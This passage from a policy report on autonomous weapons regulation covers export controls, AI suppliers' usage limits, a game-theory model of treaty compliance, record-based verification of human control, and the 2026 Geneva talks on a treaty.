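An exporting government can also set conditions on what happens after delivery. In end-use monitoring, its officials visit the buyer's depots and check serial numbers to make sure nobody has resold the weapons. The United States runs two programmes of this kind, Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry. These checks work well for aircraft, which a buyer keeps for decades, but less well for a munition that destroys itself. If an inspector finds only 900 of the 1,000 munitions a country bought, the army can say it fired the other 100, and the inspector would need records of each strike to verify this.

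Monitoring still gives the seller some influence, because a buyer that wants more munitions has a reason to cooperate. That influence disappears if another supplier offers the same weapon without inspections.

A manufacturer could go further and build in a technical lock. The munition might need a code that expires after a year, or it might arm only inside an agreed area. American nuclear weapons have had code locks since the 1960s, so the idea is not new. An expiring code would make stolen stock of the example munition useless to most thieves. A geographic limit would be less reliable because it depends on navigation signals that an enemy can jam or fake.

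Sellers want locks because they give them control over munitions they have sold, and buyers may refuse them for that reason. A government at war will not want its munitions to stop working because a foreign company or ministry has withheld a code. Skilled engineers might also remove the lock by replacing the munition's computer with one that costs a few hundred dollars.

### Limits that AI suppliers set

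Companies that provide AI as a service keep more power after the sale than chip makers do, because they can refuse some requests, change the model, or withdraw it. Wei and Shu (2026) examine this power in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, using the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic began offering its Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies through the software company Palantir in late 2024, and in July 2025 it announced a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

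Anthropic's safeguards covered domestic surveillance as well as fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused to drop them, the Pentagon treated it as a supply-chain risk, according to the press reports that Wei and Shu cite. The label implies that the government saw a supplier that set conditions as a danger to its operations.

Wei and Shu mostly share that worry. They argue that a state should control which model it uses, when it updates the model, what limits apply and who approves an action. An army should be able to replace one company's model with another's without disrupting its work. They are right that a private firm's terms of service are an odd place to settle a question of war, since the company can change those terms whenever it likes and voters cannot remove its managers.

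But if armies follow this advice, supplier limits will lose most of their effect. One company's refusal would only delay an army until it switched to another supplier, unless every capable supplier refused too. The limits also don't apply to anyone who runs a downloaded open model on their own computer. A munition that recognises vehicles needs only a small vision program, which engineers can train without help from a leading AI company. Supplier limits are more relevant to large systems like Maven.

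They also affect the wrong users first, those that already have some safeguards. The Pentagon has lawyers, testers and a directive on autonomous weapons, and it argued with its supplier in public. Nvidia, by contrast, had no say in what happened to the computers that reached Zaporizhzhia.

### Who gets to keep the weapons?

One objection to export controls is that they protect the lead of well-armed states. The 35 members of the MTCR can build for themselves the weapons they discourage one another from selling. A small country facing a stronger neighbour may need cheap autonomous munitions more than any of these members, and refusing to sell them to it does not reduce the neighbour's arsenal.

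Recent American policy makes this objection harder to dismiss. In September 2025 the United States announced that it would review some drone exports as if they were fighter aircraft, which exempts them from the presumption of refusal. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reports that an American official said the change would make the country "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further and calls the targeted spread of American missiles and drones "part of the solution". The argument for arming allies is serious, but if MTCR members reinterpret a limit when it costs them sales, other governments can reasonably suspect that the limit was never only about safety.

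Defenders of export controls can answer that people in poorer countries suffer most when these weapons spread. None of the seven African countries in Lyammouri and Milnes's count belongs to the MTCR, but armed groups attack their soldiers and civilians, so their governments have as much reason as the US government to keep autonomous munitions away from those groups.

This answer works for armed groups, but less well for governments that want to defend themselves. Controls on sales to governments would be fairer if every buyer, including the seller's allies, faced the same test of conduct, as the Arms Trade Treaty requires. They would also be easier to justify if the sellers accepted limits on their own weapons, such as a ban on those that target people. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at least offered access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks to states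 that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. No current regime for drones offers a comparable bargain.

### The example munition and a home-built copy

The available controls would affect a company that wants to export the example munition very differently from an armed group trying to build something similar from a commercial airframe, a camera, a small computer and explosives.

| Tool | Munition for export | Home-built copy |
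|---|---|---|
| MTCR | Not covered, unless it can fly 300 km | Not covered |
| Wassenaar lists | Licence needed in member states | A few parts at most |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Risk test probably applies if the seller's state is a party | No finished weapon for anyone to assess |
| Chip and engine controls | May delay the manufacturer | Raise the price and slow production |
| End-use monitoring | Works while the buyer cooperates | None |
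| Technical locks | Work until someone replaces the computer | The builder leaves them out |
| AI supplier limits | Matter only if the maker depends on that supplier | Open-source software avoids them |

The Wassenaar list and the Arms Trade Treaty would be the main controls on the exported munition. They could keep it from an abusive government if the exporting state took the risk test seriously and no rival would sell a substitute. Technical locks and inspections would then make it harder for the munition to reach someone else.

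A group that assembles its own weapons doesn't need a licence that a government could refuse, so only controls on components affect home-built weapons much. These controls could reduce the number of attacks if supply is the main constraint, as Lyammouri and Milnes believe. Suppose a group would otherwise build 200 drones, of which 15% would reach their targets, giving 30 hits. Halving production with these controls would halve the hits to 15. But if the group obtained software that raised its success rate to 75%, in the middle of the range that CSIS reports for Ukraine, its 100 drones would make 75 hits.

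## Which rules would states with opposed interests accept and keep?

Export controls fail when one capable supplier ignores them, and rules built on the other frames also depend on cooperation. States have to agree to a rule, then keep it even when breaking it would help them win. Their agreement is not good evidence that they will comply, because governments readily accept duties that nobody can check.

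### When does it pay to keep a rule?

Suppose two rival states agree to a rule on autonomous weapons and decide each year whether to keep it. The table shows one state's scores for one year.

| | The rival complies | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat | 5 | 1 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In any single year a state does better by cheating, whatever its rival does. Yet both states do better if both comply (3 points each) than if both cheat (1 point each). Repetition can make compliance worthwhile, because a state that cheats now may lose its rival's cooperation later.

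Let *d* be the weight each government gives to next year compared with this one, and *q* the chance that its rival detects cheating in a given year. If that happens, both sides abandon the rule for good. Cheating gains a state 2 points this year (5 − 3). Getting caught costs it 2 points (3 − 1) in every later year, and those losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*). That is 18 points for a patient government with *d* = 0.9, but only 3 for an impatient one with *d* = 0.6. Write *T* for the score from undetected cheating, *R* for mutual compliance and *P* for mutual cheating. Compliance then pays if:

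*q* ≥ (*T* − *R*)(1 − *d*) / (*d*(*R* − *P*))

The patient government will comply if its rival has at least an 11% chance of catching it. The impatient one will comply only if that chance is at least 67%, and a government with *d* below 0.5 will not comply even if it is certain to be caught. A government that fears losing a war this year may well be that impatient.

The scores are invented, but they show that a rule is more fragile when cheating brings a larger gain. If cheating were worth 9 points instead of 5, deterring the patient government would require a 33% chance of detection, and even certain detection would not deter the impatient one. Autonomous weapons do offer large gains. They cope with jamming, and Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that they may also ease shortages of soldiers.

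### What can a rival observe?

Suppose both states promise that an operator will approve every strike by the example munition. Engineers could remove the approval step by changing a setting, and the munition would look the same in flight. If the rival had only a 5% chance of noticing, even the patient government would do better by cheating.

A rule about the operator's attention is even harder to enforce this way. An army's own officers may struggle to tell a vigilant operator from one who defers to the machine, so a foreign government has almost no chance. The army may also break the rule without deciding to, because its operators get tired or come to trust the machine, and a rival's threats won't correct a lapse that neither side can see.

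The frames differ in how much a state would gain by cheating and how likely others are to find out:

| Rule | What a state gains by breaking it | What others could observe |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Speed, and strikes despite jamming | Little, unless armies keep records that outsiders can check |
| Limits on area, time and targets | Longer and wider searches | Strikes outside the limits, if the state has announced them |
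| Legal review | Faster fielding | Whether a state publishes its conclusions, but not how strict it was |
| Duties graded by risk | Fewer safeguards and approvals | Very little, because the ratings are internal |
| No targeting of people | A cheap weapon against infantry | Recovered munitions and their software |
| Export controls | Sales and influence | Weapons and parts that turn up abroad |
| Hotlines and notice of accidents | Little, except from a well-timed lie | Whether the rival answers |

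States accept hotlines easily because they seldom gain by ignoring them. Violations of export controls are relatively easy to observe, but detecting them deters states only if someone responds, as the failed arms embargo on Libya showed.

Some duties need no enforcement by rivals because they serve an army's own interests. An army wants reliable munitions, for example, because a faulty one may miss the enemy or hit its own troops. This self-interest is a reason to expect some parts of a control rule to last, especially limits that commanders would set anyway. It is a weaker reason to expect armies to take care with civilians on the other side of the front.

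Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal so much that they endanger the inspected state. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own military weaknesses. The period's most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive UN inspections even though, on this account, it had nothing to hide. It believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

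Software makes the trade-off worse. An inspector who could read the example munition's target profile would learn whether the munition attacks people, but also which shapes and heat patterns it looks for, and so how to disguise a vehicle from it. Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that arming costs something, may fail, and becomes public as soon as it succeeds. Those assumptions fit battleships, but a new target profile costs little to upload, and the army can keep it secret until the munition strikes.

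### Checking the records after an attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, accept that inspectors cannot prove in advance that a weapon has no autonomous mode. They propose checking afterwards whether a person ordered each attack. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes an updated version of the scheme:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who the operator and commander were. The weapon keeps its own record of when it fired.
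2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a single bit of the record. Nobody can work back from the code to the record.
3. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores the hash with the time of the command. It sends both to a matching box on the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. An international organisation collects the codes, while the army keeps the records.
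5. Months later, when the records no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks for some of them and checks that they still match their codes.

If the weapon fired before the command, or never received a code from the station, nobody at that station ordered the attack. The organisation could choose attacks at random or pick suspicious ones. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could direct.

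Random checks could deter violations even if they covered only a small share of attacks. Suppose an army makes 20 forbidden attacks in a year and reports them as human-controlled. If the organisation checks 5% of all attacks, its chance of picking at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. It would need to check only about 0.6% of attacks to reach the 11% chance that deters the patient government.

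This calculation assumes that every weapon carries a working box. An army could hide some weapons from the organisation, though it might leave other evidence. For example, the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so no one could have commanded them by radio at the moment of impact. Some weapons also destroy themselves when they strike. Altmann would have them send their data to the control station first, but jamming can block that message. An honest army might then have no proof that its operator had approved the attack.

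The scheme is also best at verifying the least useful form of control. An operator could approve every match within seconds and still leave a perfect set of codes. The underlying records would reveal more, including the picture and how long the operator had to study it. But armies would have to hand those records over, and the Pentagon had not published its findings on the Minab strike eight months later. Altmann thinks the technology would be cheap and that political will is the main obstacle.

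Under the text adopted in September 2026, the scheme would have no approval to verify. States could adapt it by sealing the commander's plan before launch, including the search area, the target profile and the traffic estimate. Investigators could then learn whether an officer had sent the example munition into an area with 50 civilian vehicles or 500. They still couldn't be sure the estimate was honest, but nobody could change it after the strike.

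Gubrud and Altmann claim in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that with such measures, no state would find the "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits" of cheating worth the risk. This claim was easier to believe before the war in Ukraine, where autonomous navigation has made drones much more effective.

### Which agreements have lasted?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compare past attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient bans on poison to the cluster munitions treaty. They judge success by whether states actually held back, not by whether they signed an agreement. They argue that a weapon's military value matters most. States weigh it against how horrible the weapon seems, and many successful bans covered weapons that were not very effective. Nuclear weapons are worse than gas by almost any humane measure, but states have kept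 them because no other weapon can do what they do.

States also find it easier to keep rules with clear lines. "No gas" is easy to understand, and each side can tell when the other has crossed the line. States had much less success with rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances but not others. In the early twentieth century they tried to restrict how armed forces used submarines and bombers. They held back at first, but the limits proved impractical in war and the restraint collapsed. This history suggests that states would struggle to keep a rule that permits the example munition on a quiet road and forbids it on a busy one, and would struggle even more with a requirement for "context-appropriate" control. A ban on targeting people has a clearer line than either.

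Complicated rules have sometimes lasted between two parties in peacetime, as with several US-Soviet missile treaties. But many states and groups can make autonomous weapons, and rules on their use have to work during the fighting.

According to Scharre and Lamberth, fear of retaliation restrains armies in wartime more than law does. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate in kind. This supports the repeated-game argument, but it also implies that fear of reprisal won't protect a village from a stronger army's munitions if the village's side can't hit back.

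Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status has had little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, yet they have followed informal export guidelines on chemical weapons since 1985. If that is right, diplomats in Geneva may have focused too much on whether a text would be binding and too little on whether violations could be detected. The finding has limits, since governments choose which agreements to make binding and may save treaties for the hardest cases. Formal agreements also help states define exactly what they have promised.

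Several agreements, including the 1925 ban on using gas, lasted without formal inspections. But states could usually observe a violation some other way, and violations that depend on software are harder to observe.

### Limits of the model

The model applies only if both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual freedom. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must be open to a deal before enforcement becomes an issue, and that each will still bargain for the best terms. A government that thinks autonomous weapons will give it a lasting lead may prefer a world without rules. Such a government faces no dilemma, and better verification would not change its mind.

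It also assumes that there are no false alarms. If a malfunction or a mistaken report had a 5% chance each year of ending the agreement, the agreement would have only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years (0.95^20). An accident would do less damage if the two sides suspended the rule for three years after a violation and then returned to it. But with this milder punishment, the patient government would need a 41% chance of detection to be deterred, instead of 11%, because it would lose less if caught. In practice, governments can choose how to respond. War on the Rocks notes that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

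A state that refuses a rule in 2026 might accept it under a new leader, who in the model could bring a different *d* or score the outcomes differently. According to New Books Network, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between adversaries possible.

Retaliation is also a poor way to enforce humanitarian rules. If one army's munitions kill civilians, its enemy has no right to kill civilians in return, and many soldiers would refuse to do so for reasons unrelated to future payoffs. The model is most useful for explaining why rivals might keep limits on weapons that threaten each other's forces, and least useful for explaining restraint towards people who can't retaliate.

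### What the main states want

States' positions in 2026 mostly fit their military interests. The United States favours voluntary norms. At the September preparatory meeting, it asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law (United Nations transcript). Its armed forces are moving faster than the talks. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for uncrewed forces is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Uncrewed weapons are not necessarily autonomous, but few governments would expect the United States to accept tight limits while it builds a command to expand their use.

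Russia agrees that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL, but it wants each state to choose the form and method of that control, and it wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. It can therefore endorse the principle without accepting any new constraint.

China was less specific, telling the same meeting that it supported the continuous development of rules on emerging technologies and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. India asked for enough time to continue deliberating, warned against stigmatising new technology, and said that states "inhabit different security realities". Israel stressed that the report did not prejudge the nature of any future agreement. By early November, Israel, Russia and the United States were resisting a timetable for a binding instrument, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relays reporting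 by *The Guardian*.

Turkey, a major drone exporter, was the most explicit. Hours before the group adopted its report, Turkey stated that the work should neither lead to a legally binding instrument nor form the basis for one (United Nations transcript). It denied that accepting the word "must" amounted to recognising customary law. It also wanted the record to show that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data, or restricted legitimate research and industry. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would meet the condition on source code and training data, because its codes reveal no software, but it would still need a treaty, which Turkey opposed.

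Military interest does not explain every position. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a long rivalry with India, but it told the November conference that the conference's decision would determine whether the convention remained credible. Ukraine, which depends on AI-guided drones, argued in September for reliable weapons and stronger legal reviews.

Most states support a treaty, but the size of the majority depends on how support is defined. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that have at some point supported a binding instrument. By 4 September, 76 had supported negotiations based on the group's text, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, or about 55%. Many want more than the text contains. The ICRC told the September meeting that the old discussion mandate was finished and urged states to settle the remaining disputes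 in treaty negotiations.

Singapore shares the hope for binding rules but urged caution, arguing that a treaty without the states most capable of building the weapons would hardly be effective. Pro-treaty states can answer that waiting for the most capable states gives those states a veto. The Geneva talks have to satisfy both concerns, and the consensus rule makes that very hard. If each of 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, there would be only a 28% chance that all of them accepted it. Governments influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a single determined opponent can still block a text.

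### Who pressed for the September deletions?

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays *The Washington Post*'s account of how the two countries weakened the report. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors, after the UN had switched off its cameras and civil-society observers had left. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number many other countries had. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it saw. Neither government answered its questions.

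Besides the wording on ethics, predictability and reliability, the two delegations reportedly removed a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack. At the preparatory meeting a few days later, Norway said that the final text also did not require humans to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets, a measure that had remained in the draft until hours before adoption. Ireland regretted the loss of legal review of weapons after modification.

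Brazil and the ICRC reported a more serious loss, the July draft's explicit prohibition (paragraph 32) on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. IANS reports that the adopted text restricts systems that cannot operate within the law of armed conflict, so a weaker provision probably replaced it. That law still forbids indiscriminate attacks, but a state could no longer cite an agreed text that bars an officer from launching the example munition unless the officer can anticipate its effects.

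The American delegation described the same process differently, saying that the group only needed more time on issues such as when to review modified systems. It praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as "critical advances". Both accounts can be partly true. Delegations did disagree about modifications, as the dispute over the word "substantial" had shown, and a deadline gives more power to a delegation that is willing to leave without a text.

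### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia held up the opening of the conference on Monday 16 November in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

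In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, had already called for a strict negotiating mandate. An Irish-led plan set aside 25 days for talks in 2027. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week:

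- **Early in the week:** A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
- **Thursday evening:** Every operative part of that proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and a new sentence suggested that the instrument would mainly clarify existing law.
- **Friday afternoon:** The proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
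- **Friday night:** This became a protocol, then an instrument that would presumably become a protocol, and then just an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- **About 2:00 on Saturday:** The text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer mentioned binding force.
- **By 3:30:** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

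The expert group received a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and to recommend its legal form, Jurist reports. States will decide later whether to make it binding.

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and its head of delegation said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. Løvold, who edits a newsletter published by the group Lex International and plainly wanted a treaty, also blames the United States. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, had predicted that both would object, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to big arms producers, including both countries. The evidence about the last few hours of the talks points mainly to Russia, but the United States had less reason to object publicly while Russia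 was already blocking the text.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". That is generous, but the mandate does commit the group to drafting an instrument, whereas earlier mandates asked for elements of one. The verb "elaborate" need not rule out a treaty, since the General Assembly created a committee in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime and adopted the convention five years later. Losing the commitment to a protocol and to prohibitions probably matters more than the change of verb.

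### Did the focus on human control cause the deadlock?

Critics of human control could argue that the phrase itself contributed to this failure. It was so vague that states spent ten years discussing what it meant, and the United States still objected to the words "human control" in March 2026. On this view, states would have found it easier to agree on a rule about weapon performance.

The deletions don't support that explanation. Delegates rearranged the wording of the general requirement of control and human judgment but kept the requirement. They removed "predictable" and "reliable", which describe performance and could equally belong in a legal review or a risk rating. They also dropped the review of modified weapons and, if Brazil and the ICRC are right, an explicit prohibition. The report includes neither controls on transfers nor the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. Two deleted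 measures did concern human control, but they were specific duties to authorise changes and review targets.

Specific new duties therefore seem to have met resistance whichever frame they came from, while general principles survived. The November dispute fits this pattern, since the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" are not specific to control. States were also already divided over whether to make new law in 2021, when most parties that spoke wanted a binding instrument and a minority replied that existing law was sufficient, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

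The focus on control may still have done some harm. Russia can endorse the phrase while leaving each state to choose its own methods, which makes agreement look closer than it is. Delegates also spent time on the order of "human", "judgment" and "control" that they could have spent on records, test results or other things that a rival could check. But there is little reason to think that Russia would have accepted those more readily. The main powers' one recent success, the American and Chinese channel for AI incidents, requires neither side to give up a weapon.

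### Routes outside the CCW

After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to act elsewhere. The least drastic alternative, which Panama suggested exploring, is to stay within the convention and use Article 8, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol. Opponents could then no longer prevent negotiations from starting, but the parties have always adopted protocols by consensus, so opponents could still block the result.

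Willing states could negotiate a separate treaty, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. They could agree on a clear line, such as a ban on targeting people, without outsiders weakening it. The United States, Russia and China would probably stay out, but the treaty would still bind its members, give their banks and manufacturers a reason to avoid the weapons, and perhaps influence outsiders, as the mine ban influenced American policy for years. It would be most stable in regions where a member's likely enemies also joined. Finland and Poland decided to leave the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined it.

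The General Assembly offers a broader version of this route because it decides by vote. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records support from about 84% of the UN's 193 members. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at a conference. It also voted to begin negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. Voting for a resolution is also much easier than giving up a weapon, so some of the 163 states may not join a treaty on autonomous weapons.

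The Assembly could also consider military uses of AI more broadly. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a new UN forum on this subject. Such a forum could take up the targeting software that the Geneva characterisation leaves out, though a broader agenda would also give states more to disagree about.

Opponents of a treaty want to keep the issue in Geneva. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive, and India warns against parallel sets of rules. They have an obvious interest in a process they can block, but some supporters of negotiations also worry about leaving it. South Africa told the September meeting that moving the talks outside the convention risked deepening divisions. The pro-treaty states could take part in the 2027 and 2028 sessions while drafting a separate text, which would give the other states a reason to compromise if they cared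 about its contents.

Small groups of rivals could also agree on narrower rules. Two states need only each other's consent, and each can punish the other by withdrawing its cooperation. India and Pakistan, for example, could agree on a drone-free strip along their border, of the kind Horowitz and Scharre have suggested. This would make an accidental war less likely, but it would not protect civilians elsewhere, such as those on a road the example munition was searching.
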